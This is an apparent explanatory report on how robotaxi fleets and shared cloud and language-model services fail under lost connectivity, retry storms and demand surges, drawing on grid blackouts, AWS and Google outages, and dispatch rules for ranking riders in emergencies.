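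Their main complaint is that the rules describe how a car comes to a stop but give very little detail on how it resumes driving. European Union rules let it resume only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires a human to interact with the system first. In Switzerland, a car that can't resume by itself needs a driver on site.

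Kröger and Brettin wrote about privately owned cars, but these rules matter more for a fleet. Suppose a phone network fails for three minutes and 500 cars stop. If each car needs one minute of an assistant's time to resume, 40 assistants will need 12 and a half minutes to release them all after the network is back. If each car needs a driver to come to it, releasing them could take all night. A strict rule for resuming is therefore a strong reason not to stop cars for a short loss of signal.

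Tandon and colleagues make the broadest criticism, arguing that stopping lowers the car's own risk but shifts the burden to other people, such as an ambulance crew that has to find another way. In one of their cases, from 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district, clustered together in narrow streets, and could not clear the road. They propose cars that can understand the people around them, including a police officer's gestures and spoken instructions. That would help in a crisis, because a person standing in front of a car doesn't need a phone network to communicate with it.

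Their evidence shows that stopping can do harm, but not how often. They tabulate 11 incidents or complaints from news reports, hearings and official filings. Such a list can't include the stops that prevented a crash, because nobody reports those. Some of the 11 count against the argument, because the cars should have stopped or stayed where they were. In one, a car drove away from police officers who had stopped it, and in another, cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires.

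### The case for stopping

When a car can't trust its sensors or its steering, stopping is usually right. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 33 metres in three seconds, far enough to cross a junction and hit anything in its path. Tandon and colleagues agree that a car should stop as soon as possible and wait if a part has failed or bad weather has degraded its sensors.

An October 2023 crash in San Francisco shows the danger of always pulling over. A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing the person into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as designed, dragging the pedestrian about six metres. The dragging began when the car moved again, although Tandon and colleagues cite the case as harm from a sudden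 stop. Cruise later changed its software to keep cars still after collisions of this kind.

A lost link is different, because the car can still sense its surroundings and steer as well as before. Press reports from Wuhan mention several rear-end collisions. If there were three among 100 stopped cars, pulling over would have caused fewer as long as less than 3% of attempts ended in a collision. Robotaxis pull over at the end of every trip, and a fleet that crashed in 3% of its drop-offs would soon be taken off the road. The figure of three is a guess, and some of the Wuhan cars were on fast ring roads, where standing still is especially dangerous and a safe place to stop may be far away. Still, the gap is so wide that better figures would be unlikely to make stopping in place look safer.

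An unanswered request for help is harder to deal with than a lost link. The car sent the request because its software was unsure, so its perception may well be in doubt. Sometimes the car already has a plan and only needs it confirmed, as at the dark signals in San Francisco. After a set time without an answer, it could go ahead slowly when the junction is clear. At other times the software has no good plan, for example because it can't tell whether a shiny patch ahead is a wet road or a metre of water. Waiting doesn't make it any safer to drive through, but the car's view of the street behind or beside it is usually reliable, so it can turn off or park there.

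The operator needs a separate rule for each kind of trouble. If the sensors or controls are faulty, the car should stop as soon as it can, using whatever still works to get out of the lane. If the car has only lost its connection or had no answer to a request for help, it should keep driving carefully until it reaches a place where stopping is harmless. A single rule is simpler to program and certify, but it can leave a working car stopped in a fast lane because of a server fault.

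### What happened when power equipment protected itself

Electricity grid operators faced a version of this choice long before robotaxi operators did. A solar plant or data centre can protect itself from a disturbance by disconnecting, but when many disconnect together, they can make the disturbance worse for everyone still connected.

The most serious recent example is the blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened an expert panel, which published its final report in 2026. The problem was high voltage. Grid operators hold voltage down partly by having power plants absorb reactive power, which does no useful work but affects nearby voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran with a fixed ratio of reactive power to useful output, so they did not absorb more when the voltage rose. Shortly after noon, operators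 had also calmed two periods of grid oscillation with measures that raised the voltage.

Then plants began to disconnect, in many cases because their protection had detected high voltage.

| Time on 28 April | What disconnected | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants and, probably, rooftop panels | 525 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada that connected several plants | 355 MW |
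| 12:33:16 to 12:33:17 | Solar plants near Badajoz | 730 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces | 930 MW |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose at the remaining plants and more of them disconnected. The losses in the table total just over 2,500 MW, about a tenth of Spain's demand at the time. The whole peninsula's grid had collapsed within six seconds of the last loss.

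The panel blamed a combination of factors besides self-protection, including the oscillations and gaps in voltage control. The Spanish government's inquiry found that too few conventional plants were available to control the voltage that day, and that some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which they were allowed to. If those plants had stayed connected a little longer, operators would have had more time, but the cascade lasted under half a minute, so no human could have done much with the extra time.

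A smaller event in the United States shows the effect more simply. On 10 July 2024 a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment tried to switch the line back on three times from each end, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds, according to the incident review by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. Each short circuit lowered the voltage nearby for less than a tenth of a second. Data centres in the area had backup systems that count such dips. After three within a minute, the system typically moves the building to its own batteries and generators, and the building stays on them until someone switches it back by hand.

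Many data centres reached the limit together, and about 1,500 MW of demand left the grid almost at once. The grid then had too much power, so frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to switch off equipment that normally supports the voltage. Nobody lost power as a result, but NERC was worried because grid operators had not expected the drop in demand and data centres are growing.

The backup systems in Virginia worked as designed. Each building kept running, and its owner would have seen the event as a successful test of the batteries. A robotaxi that tries its link three times, then stops and waits for a person, follows much the same logic. Its operator could also record 500 safe stops as successes on an evening when traffic stopped across the city.

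### Ride-through rules and staggered settings

Grid engineers responded to such problems with ride-through, a requirement that equipment stay connected and working through a short disturbance. The rule is usually a curve showing how long equipment must stay connected during a disturbance of a given depth. Under European rules, for example, a large wind farm may have to stay connected for about 0.15 seconds when the voltage drops almost to zero, and for longer when the drop is shallower. The owner may disconnect the equipment to protect it only when a disturbance goes beyond the curve and becomes dangerous to the equipment.

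Such rules often reverse earlier ones. A 2003 American standard required small solar installations to disconnect quickly during grid disturbances, which made sense while there were few of them. That rule became dangerous as installations multiplied, and the 2018 version requires them to ride through many of the same disturbances.

Germany had a related problem with identical settings. It had required solar panels to switch off when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, slightly above the normal 50. By about 2011 so many panels had this setting that one small rise in frequency could have removed more power than the 3,000 MW that the continental grid keeps in reserve for sudden losses. From 2012 the government had hundreds of thousands of installations adjusted to switch off at different frequencies or reduce their output gradually. This made the grid safer without making any single panel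 safer, because a rise in frequency would now remove power a little at a time.

Both ideas apply to cars. A ride-through rule for robotaxis would state how long a car with no faults must keep driving safely without its link. Suppose a car ignores any gap shorter than two minutes, since most dead spots are brief. After that, it finishes its trip under stricter limits and accepts no new trips. If the link is still down at a random time between 10 and 30 minutes after the loss, the car parks in the nearest suitable place on a list stored on board. If 500 cars lost their links at the same time, they would park at about 25 a minute instead of all at once. A fault in the sensors or brakes would override the timetable at any point.

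The times are only examples, and an operator would have to set them from its own records of how long link failures last. Staggering also spreads the demand for parking over time without reducing it, a limit that the German case doesn't show. If the district has 300 free spaces, 200 of the 500 cars will still have to go somewhere else.

The comparison with grids also understates the danger of continuing. A wind farm that stays connected too long mainly damages itself, but a car that keeps driving too long may hit someone. A car without a link also can't check whether a bridge ahead is still standing, while a wind farm can measure the voltage exactly. A car that loses its link should therefore keep driving for a much shorter time in an earthquake zone, where the streets may have changed, than after a server fault in good weather. It can detect some of the difference itself, from signs such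 as strong shaking, smoke or several unlit traffic signals in a row.

Companies are unlikely to choose the right times for their units to disconnect or stop if left to decide for themselves. A plant owner who disconnects early protects the plant but leaves others to keep the grid running, which is why grid authorities made ride-through compulsory. A robotaxi operator is held responsible for any crash its moving car causes, but most of the harm from a blocked street falls on others, as with understaffing. The operator will therefore tend to stop its cars sooner than the city would want.

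## Stopping an overload from sustaining itself

Ride-through rules get cars past a short fault in a service they share, but they rely on the service returning once engineers have repaired it. Sometimes the service stays overloaded long after the fault is gone, because unanswered requests piled up during the outage and the machines that sent them tried again. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this "metastable failure" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* and noted that such failures are easy to explain afterwards but hard to foresee.

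### How a retry storm works

A metastable failure starts when a trigger, such as a fault or a surge, sets off a reaction that adds work. The added work keeps the overload going after the trigger has ended. Suppose a hypothetical dispatch service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A fault cuts its capacity to 400 for one minute, so it falls behind by 400 requests a second, and 24,000 are waiting when the fault ends. If nothing adds work, the service then has room for 200 extra requests a second and clears the backlog in two minutes.

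That assumes callers wait however long an answer takes. Suppose instead that each caller waits ten seconds and then sends the request again, up to three times. The first retries arrive 20 seconds into the fault. After another 20 seconds the load reaches 3,200 a second, because each of the 800 new requests a second now leads to four attempts. By the end of the minute the queue holds about 96,000 attempts, which the repaired service needs 96 seconds to work through. Every new request therefore waits longer than ten seconds and its caller sends it three more times, so the load stays at 3,200 a second against a capacity of 1,000. The service is always busy, but almost all its answers go to callers that have stopped waiting.

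The same fault lasting 15 seconds would have done no harm, since no caller would have waited as long as ten seconds. Once the retry storm has started, though, it is hard to stop. At four attempts per request, the service can keep up only if new requests fall below 250 a second, less than a third of normal. Emptying the queue once doesn't work, because over the next ten seconds about 24,000 retries arrive from callers that were already waiting, along with 8,000 new requests, and the service can handle only 10,000 of them. Engineers have to empty the queue and hold back the callers at the same time.

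### What surveys and models have found

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that fitted the pattern, then added one from inside Twitter. The 22 failures came from 11 organisations and included at least four of the 15 major outages of the previous decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs triggered about 45% of them, and load spikes about 35%. In over half the cases, engineers recovered through load shedding, which means refusing or cutting some demand to serve the rest. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. The survey can't show how common these failures are, because companies mostly publish reports about their worst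 incidents, and some reports were too brief to classify with confidence.

Operators accept the risk because it saves money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If the operator adds a cache, a store of recent answers that handles nine requests in ten, the service can take 3,000 a second. It runs cheaply for years, until the cache fails and all 3,000 reach the database. An overload can also sustain itself without many retries. In a simpler example from Huang and colleagues, a service has a load of 700 and a capacity of 1,000, which briefly drops to 600. Retries double the load to 1,400, so the service stays overloaded even after its full capacity returns.

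Later researchers tried to predict which services are at risk. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a service that could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. Callers waited five seconds and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the service stayed overloaded for the remaining half hour of the simulation, although new requests needed only half its capacity. Its queue had room for 150 requests, and when they reduced this to 35, the service recovered. At ten requests a second, a queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so in a surge it fills with requests that callers have already given up on. A queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, within the callers' five-second limit.

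*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, shows how to estimate recovery times. Its model tracks how many requests are queued and how many are waiting to be retried, and gives the most likely next change for each combination. In the main example, a service that can handle ten requests a second receives 9.5. The queue tends to shrink while it holds fewer than about 65 requests. Above that, it tends to grow if enough retries are pending. After a surge, the simulated queue was still full ten minutes later, but cutting arrivals to eight a second emptied it quickly. The paper also proves that a service stuck in this way always recovers eventually by chance, but for one pair of linked servers it estimates a time scale of ten million seconds, or nearly four months.

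Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, asked why a system gets into this state when each of its parts is trying to recover. When a caller retries a request, it lengthens the server's queue, and because the server works through the queue in order, the caller is left waiting behind old attempts. They proved that a metastable failure requires a cycle in which each part's attempt to recover disturbs the next, although such a cycle doesn't always lead to a failure. An operator can therefore look for cycles before anything goes wrong. For example, robotaxis are part of a cycle if one stops in a lane to request help and this makes the cars behind it stop and request help too. The researchers' preferred remedy is to put retries in a separate queue and serve new requests first. However, their proof applies to simplified models, and the cycle in the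 one real incident they studied in depth was hard to find without the company's own post-mortem.

### Two slow recoveries

On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of an AWS program interfered with each other and left an empty address record for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, systems in the Northern Virginia region became unable to connect to the database at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m.

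The longer part of the outage came after DynamoDB recovered. EC2, the service through which customers rent virtual servers, holds a lease on each of its physical machines and checks it every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours when the database returned. The software that manages the leases then tried to renew all of them. There were so many that renewals timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Although nothing was broken any longer, the software made no progress, a state AWS described as "congestive collapse".

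AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several other measures, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting selected machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m. The backlog then moved to the system that connects new servers to the network. Servers started without a working connection and failed their health checks, and automatic software then took healthy capacity out of use. EC2 was fully normal at 1:50 p.m., 11 hours 25 minutes after the end of the original fault, which had lasted 2 hours 37 minutes. AWS has since promised to test lease recovery at scale, limit incoming work according to the length of the queue, and cap how much capacity failed health checks can remove.

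Google Cloud had a shorter outage on 12 June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), published by the customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report. A policy entry with blank fields spread to every region within seconds and crashed the software that checks every request to Google's cloud services. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40.

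Smaller regions recovered first. In larger ones, such as us-central1, so many copies of the checking software restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not programmed the copies to wait random intervals before trying again. Engineers slowed the restarts and sent some of the traffic to other databases, and full recovery in us-central1 took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes. Knock-on effects lasted until after 6 p.m., roughly seven hours after the start, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. The outage also took down Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first official notice.

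The AWS collapse is the clearer case of a metastable failure, since it continued for nearly two hours after the database recovered and ended only when engineers intervened. Google's engineers responded to the rush of restarts before it was clear whether it would have subsided on its own.

### Defences and what they cost

If 1,000 machines lose a connection together and each retries after exactly two seconds, they all return at once. The usual remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, in which each machine waits longer after every failure, perhaps one second, then two, then four, and adds a random amount to spread out the retries. In *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of switching between language-model providers, the main provider failed and 100 requests moved at once to a backup that might accept only 15 a minute. Without backoff or jitter, the refused requests came back every two seconds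 and repeatedly exhausted the limit. Even with perfectly spaced requests, a backup with that limit would need almost seven minutes to accept all 100. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of such failures, recommends backoff with jitter, though its evidence comes from the same set of tests.

Jitter spreads retries over time without reducing their number. In the invented storm, each request would still lead to four attempts. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that backoff ended the storm in their model because the waits grew until the server had time to clear its queue. But in *RetryGuard*, Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025) consider backoff ineffective in long overloads, when the service has no room for the retries however late they arrive. They tested retry settings on AWS at 150% to 200% of capacity. The legacy setting made about two retries per request and cost ten times as much as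 their own tool, which switches retries off during a long overload. Even so, 19.8% of requests failed under the legacy setting, compared with 18.8% under the tool.

A retry budget limits the number of retries directly. If the invented service accepts retries only up to 10% of new requests, its load can't exceed 880 requests a second, and it clears its backlog in a little over three minutes. However, most callers whose first request failed don't get a second attempt, even if one would have succeeded.

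Circuit breakers go further by making the caller stop sending requests for a while after a set number of failures, then try a single request to see whether the service has recovered. This gives an overloaded service time to recover, but it also wastes any remaining capacity. A service at half capacity could still answer half its callers, but a breaker that cuts off all of them prevents this. In a fleet, the breakers also need random timers, or every unit will test the service at the same moment.

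With load shedding, the service refuses excess requests immediately and keeps the wait in its queue shorter than the callers' time limit. After the repair, the invented service could then give 1,000 useful answers a second while only 800 new requests arrive, so the retries gradually disappear. During the fault, however, it has to refuse about half of all requests. Each refusal must take very little work and should include a wait time, because a caller that retries at once adds to the load.

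An operator can also divide a service into cells, which are separate copies with their own queues and databases, each serving a fixed share of the fleet. An overload in one cell then doesn't spread to the others. But several small cells need more spare capacity in total than one large pool, as is also true of pools of remote assistants. Cells also don't protect against a shared cause. Google's regions were separate copies, but a single policy entry crashed all of them.

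Holding spare capacity costs money every day, but renting it at the last minute is risky. During the AWS outage, servers that were already running kept working, but attempts to start new ones failed for hours. An operator that had planned to rent more servers when a surge began could not have got them. Spare capacity is not enough by itself, though. The service that Isaacs and colleagues simulated was half idle before its surge and still got stuck in overload, and the invented service would need more than three times its normal capacity to keep up with its own retries.

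The only drawback of restarting in groups is delay. For example, 4,000 robotaxis might lose their link to a login server that can admit 20 a second, with each car trying again if it gets no answer within 30 seconds. If they all try at once, 600 get in before the rest time out. The other 3,400 try again, but their new attempts queue behind 3,400 expired ones. The server takes almost three minutes to process the expired attempts, and by then the new ones have expired too. No more cars get in, much as AWS could not renew its leases. If the operator instead admits 500 cars every 30 seconds, each gets in on its first attempt and the whole fleet is back in under four minutes. The last group waits three and a half minutes before it can start.

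### How electricity grids shed and restore load

Grid operators have long used staged disconnection. When power plants fail and the grid's frequency drops, automatic relays cut off some customers before more plants disconnect to avoid damage. In continental Europe, at least six stages together disconnect roughly 45% of demand. The first stage begins when the frequency falls from its normal 50 hertz to 49.0, and the last mandatory stage begins at 48.0. Each relay measures the frequency at its own location, so the scheme works without a communications network. The scheme can still fail, and during the Iberian blackout the stages operated but did not stop the collapse.

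Robotaxis could similarly use how long they wait for replies to decide what to send. If the dispatch service takes more than two seconds to answer, each car could stop sending diagnostic data. After five seconds, it could stop sending everything except trip orders and requests for help. The load would fall in steps even if headquarters could not send an instruction.

Load shedding went wrong in Texas in February 2021, when a winter storm disabled many power plants and the grid operator ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts of demand. The utilities planned to rotate the outages, but after they exempted circuits that supplied hospitals and other critical sites, many had too few circuits left to rotate. Some homes had no power for days. Utilities also cut off gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical, which further reduced the fuel supply to gas-fired power plants. An operator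 that sheds load therefore has to know which requests its recovery depends on. For a robotaxi fleet, these might include logins by repair staff and the messages that send out retrieval crews.

Restoring power takes as much care as cutting it. Fridges, heaters and air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times. When power returns after a few hours, they all switch on together, and a district can draw twice its usual load or more. Operators therefore reconnect one block of customers at a time and wait for the frequency to settle before reconnecting the next. A common American rule limits each block to about 5% of the generating capacity running at the time, so the blocks get larger as more plants return.

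A fleet operator could copy that rule by setting the size of each restart group from the capacity it has just measured, instead of following a fixed timetable. However, a cloud service can't switch off its callers the way a grid operator can cut demand by opening a switch. It has to refuse each attempt separately, and each refusal may trigger another attempt.

### Overloaded language models

Language-model services are especially prone to overload because a single request can occupy an expensive processor for many seconds, and demand can rise faster than a company can install more processors. In March 2025, a new image generator in ChatGPT drew so many users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that its processors were "melting" and announced temporary limits. That July, Anthropic announced weekly limits for its coding agent, Claude Code, partly because some customers were running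 it around the clock. An agent may keep retrying after a person would have become tired or annoyed and given up, until its program makes it stop.

Neither episode was a retry storm, but Isaacs and colleagues list an OpenAI outage among recent metastable failures, probably the one in December 2024. In that outage, new monitoring software on every machine overloaded the system that coordinates them. Engineers struggled to remove the software because they needed the overloaded system to do it.

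The most detailed evidence on retries comes from an experiment in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026). Zhang and Wang ran a small language model on one processor that could answer about 2.8 calls a second. They sent it calls at 60% of that rate, raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60%. Each call contained a prompt of about 12,000 tokens, or word pieces, similar in length to those in real conversation records. The client gave up on a call after two minutes and retried it up to three times. Without retries, service returned to normal within nine minutes of the surge. With retries, the client received no answer in time to any call it made in the 12 minutes after the surge. Calls at 60% of capacity make a load of 240% when each is attempted four times, by the same arithmetic as in the invented storm.

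Zhang and Wang found that having the model drop a call as soon as the client gave up raised the share of later calls answered to only about 14%. Clients gave up after two minutes, and the queue held two minutes' worth of attempts, so a retry typically reached the front with less than half a second left. The model started reading the prompt, the client gave up, and the next retry joined the back of the queue. About four-fifths of the model's reading went to prompts it later dropped. The standard counter of prompts processed missed much of this work, so software that used it to decide when to add processors would have underestimated the load.

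Other controls did restore service, but they differed in which calls they saved.

| Control | Surge calls eventually answered | Later calls eventually answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 52% | none |
| Retry budget of 10% | about 53% | about 83% |
| Queue limit of 100 | about 41% | practically all |
| Joining each retry to the call already in progress | all | all |

"Later" here means at least two minutes after the surge. Joining retries looks best, but nearly half of the surge calls took more than two minutes to answer, and some of the later calls were also answered late. Joining also works only if the model keeps processing a call after the client disconnects. When Zhang and Wang made it drop abandoned calls at once, retries had nothing to join and service did not recover. Waiting ten seconds before dropping the calls solved this. Joining helps an agent that can't finish its task without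 the answer, but not a chatbot user who has already closed the window. Likewise, a robotaxi that repeats its request for a human assistant should keep its place in the queue.

The experiment used one processor, artificial traffic and a two-minute limit. If clients waited ten minutes instead, the same storm could start only once the backlog reached about ten minutes, which is less likely on an ordinary day. After a surge of 1.5 times capacity, the service recovered even with retries on.

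### What a smaller model gives up

A company that runs out of capacity can send some requests to a smaller model, which can handle more calls per second. On the same type of processor, Zhang and Wang measured about 1.1 calls a second for a model with 14 billion parameters and 2.8 for one with 7 billion. The smaller model has to be loaded before the surge because the processor can't answer any requests while the model loads.

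Switching to another model doesn't help if both models depend on the service that failed. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the settings of a safety filter that checks requests for all its Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026). The filter lost capacity, and customers in several regions got overload errors for nearly two hours. The smallest models, sold as Flash-Lite, failed along with the largest. Google Cloud's customer support assistant also failed because it ran on Gemini. Engineers reversed the change and added capacity. Most errors stopped at 6:00 a.m. for customers who had paid to reserve capacity, and 20 minutes later for those who paid by use. Google Cloud did not report whether retries had prolonged the outage.

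The company could have kept answering by bypassing the filter. Google plans something similar for the policy checks that failed in June 2025, letting requests through if a check breaks. That is reasonable for a check on customers' usage limits, but bypassing a safety filter is riskier, especially during a disaster, when frightened people may be asking about chemicals or medicines. Customers could avoid the shared filter by moving to another company's model, but if thousands do so at once, they may hit that company's limits, as the 100 requests in *ContinuityBench* did.

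The quality of the answers also falls, and users may not know why. ChatGPT has software that decides which questions need its slower, more careful model. This software broke for part of a day in August 2025, just after GPT-5 launched, and Altman said the fault had made the new model seem "way dumber". A weaker model is good enough for many questions, such as how to word an email. But in an emergency more people ask about things that are rare in training data, such as how to shut off an unfamiliar gas system, and a small model is more likely to get these wrong. A company that switches to a smaller model should tell users, and keep the larger one for questions where a mistake could hurt someone.

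For a coding agent, pausing may be safer than switching to a weaker model. An agent halfway through changing a company's database can save its progress and wait an hour, usually with little harm. If a weaker model takes over midway, it may misread the plan and damage the data, and repairs could take much longer than the outage.

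## Deciding who is served first in a demand surge

Turning away some requests rarely matters much on an ordinary day. Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of the 3.9 million trips requested in California in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, and most people whose requests went unfulfilled could presumably try again a few minutes later. In a crisis there may be several requests for every car, and the order in which dispatch answers them can determine whether a nurse reaches the hospital.

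### What dispatch optimises on a normal day

Dispatch software typically scores the possible pairings of available cars with waiting riders and picks the set with the best total. The score may combine the rider's wait, the distance the car drives empty and the fare. *Improving Critical Buildings Energy Resilience via Shared Autonomous Electric Vehicles* (Liu, Abdin and Puchinger, 2024) used a simple version in a simulation of 30 cars in the Paris region. Its software minimised total waiting time, with a weight of 0.01 on the time cars spent driving empty and 0.001 on charging. A minute of a passenger's time counted as much as 100 minutes of empty driving.

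Such a rule works well until there are too few cars. In the simulation, nobody waited when there were 300 passengers a day. Total waiting time was 162 minutes with 400 passengers, 2,934 minutes with 500, and 10,406 minutes with 600, an average of more than 17 minutes for each of the 600.

In a crisis the operator has aims besides keeping waits short, and most of them make somebody wait longer. Clearing the roads for ambulances means taking cars off them, and saving charge means refusing long trips. Reaching a person in danger may mean driving past riders who are closer, and keeping a car for a later emergency means leaving it parked while riders wait. Software that minimises waiting will do none of this unless the operator changes its weights. Its objective also includes no penalty for sending cars into a traffic jam that they would make worse. Liu and colleagues left the road network out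 of their model, so the cars in it could never slow each other down.

### The Fourth of July gridlock

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the northern edge of San Francisco to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Closing the bridge left fewer ways out of the Presidio, the park beside it. Mayor Daniel Lurie had encouraged visitors to walk, cycle, or use public transport or ride-hailing, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026).

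*Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reported that by 9 p.m. on July 4, 66% of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less. Uber called this twice as bad as a busy air-show Saturday the previous October. A long line of stalled Waymos blocked Edie Road, which leads to one of the park's roundabouts, and more than 30 others sat for hours in the only parking area for the show. Many people lost phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Philip Koopman told the station that lost communications and too few remote assistants can each leave cars stuck. Clearing the cars took several hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

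Waymo said "extreme traffic congestion" had disrupted "several" of its vehicles. It told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had also contributed (*Take me Waymo, I'm home*). Many of the vehicles drove away when the traffic cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow. The company declined to give KQED any numbers.

Mayor Daniel Lurie's office did not mention Waymo in its first statement. Twelve days later, Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough", according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). He wrote that the cars had struggled even before the fireworks began, then stopped in traffic lanes and trapped public shuttle buses. He also cited reports that manual overrides meant for public safety staff had not worked, according to ABC7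 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

Waymo's cars probably worsened the jam rather than causing it. Uber, a competitor, had reason to blame them, but even Rafael Mandelman, the supervisor who wants the state to consider banning Waymos from major events, called them one part of a "stew of bad things". A bus passenger told KQED that the bus moved less than a block in 45 minutes while human drivers around it broke traffic laws. Nobody has published an estimate of how much delay the robotaxis added.

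### What one more trip does to a jam

A trip into a traffic jam uses far more of the fleet's time than the dispatch software estimates. If a 20-minute trip takes two hours, the car completes one trip in the time it would normally complete six. Unanswered requests then build up, and software designed to reduce waiting will send in more cars. Each car uses the road twice, entering empty and leaving with a passenger. A queued car takes up about seven metres, so 30 of them fill more than 200 metres of lane. On a single-lane road, one car that can't move holds up everyone behind it.

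Charge runs down more slowly. Suppose a stationary robotaxi draws 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, and has a 90-kilowatt-hour battery. It could run for 30 hours on a full charge, but only three hours on a 10% charge. On these assumptions, the cars that needed towing had probably entered the park with little charge left. They may have been dispatched because they seemed to have enough for a short trip at normal speed. Liu and colleagues never let a car fall below 20%, which would power this stationary car for six hours.

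An operator can break this cycle by capping the number of its cars inside the crowded area and picking riders up only at its edge. Riders who can't walk there would need an exception. The operator can also check that each car has enough charge to make the trip in jammed traffic, with some to spare.

Mandelman's ban would be simpler, but Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor, told ABC7 that it could only be a short-term answer because a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency-room technician still has to get to work. Waymo has not said whether or when it stopped accepting trips into the Presidio that night.

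### Ten cars and 25 requests

A cap on cars doesn't determine which riders get the remaining cars. In a hypothetical example, ten cars are free when 23 requests arrive within a few seconds, and two more requests arrive ten minutes later. Fifteen riders are near, and each takes up a car for 20 minutes, including the drive to the pick-up. The other ten are far away, and each takes up a car for 40 minutes. The requests arrive in a repeating order: near, far, near, far, near. The 14th, 22nd, 24th and 25th are urgent, perhaps because the riders are hospital staff or need somewhere to plug in medical equipment.

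| Rule | Average wait | Waits of the four urgent riders, in minutes | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 19 minutes | 20, 40, 30, 50 | 50 minutes |
| Nearest first | 15 minutes | 40, 40, 30, 10 | 40 minutes |
| Triple fare | 4 minutes, for the 13 who ride | 20 and 10; two get no car | 20 minutes |
| Urgent first | 21 minutes | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 60 minutes |
| Urgent first, with two cars in reserve | 25 minutes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 60 minutes |

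First come, first served is easy to explain and most people consider it fair, but in a blackout it favours whoever still has a phone signal. Serving the nearest riders first gives the lowest average wait of the rules that serve everyone, because short trips free cars sooner. But every distant rider waits at least 20 minutes, and two of the urgent riders wait 40. Serving the nearest first could do real harm if the disaster is worst at the edge of the city.

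The price row assumes that tripling the fare makes 12 people give up, including two urgent riders who can't afford it. The average wait falls to four minutes, mostly because half the queue has left.

Serving urgent riders first adds less than two minutes to the average wait compared with order of arrival, but two ordinary riders now wait an hour. Reserving two cars for urgent riders saves the two late urgent riders ten minutes each, but it raises the average wait by four minutes and makes five people wait an hour. That doesn't seem worthwhile here unless a ten-minute delay could be fatal. Reserving cars is much more useful in a traffic jam, because if every trip takes two hours, an urgent rider without a reserved car could wait most of that time for the next free one.

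Both rules depend on knowing who is urgent. If all 25 riders mark their trips as urgent, the operator is back to serving them in order of arrival. It could instead let hospitals or emergency dispatchers register urgent trips, though this would miss people whom no institution knows about. The label also needs limits, as it does when staff rank requests for remote assistance, because anyone in immediate danger needs an ambulance and nearly every trip in an evacuation is urgent. In an ordinary surge, a sensible rule would be to serve a small class of verified urgent trips first and then the nearest riders, with a limit on how long anyone waits.

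### Raising prices in an emergency

Ride-hailing companies have long used price to ration cars. Uber doubled its fares in New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, arguing that drivers would otherwise stay at home. In July 2014 it agreed with the state's attorney general to limit fares during emergencies, under a law against price gouging. The agreement based the limit on fares from the preceding 60 days, excluding the three days with the highest prices. That December, during the siege of a café in central Sydney, Uber's software raised fares to about four times normal as people tried to leave the area. Uber then made trips out of the centre free and refunded those who had paid.

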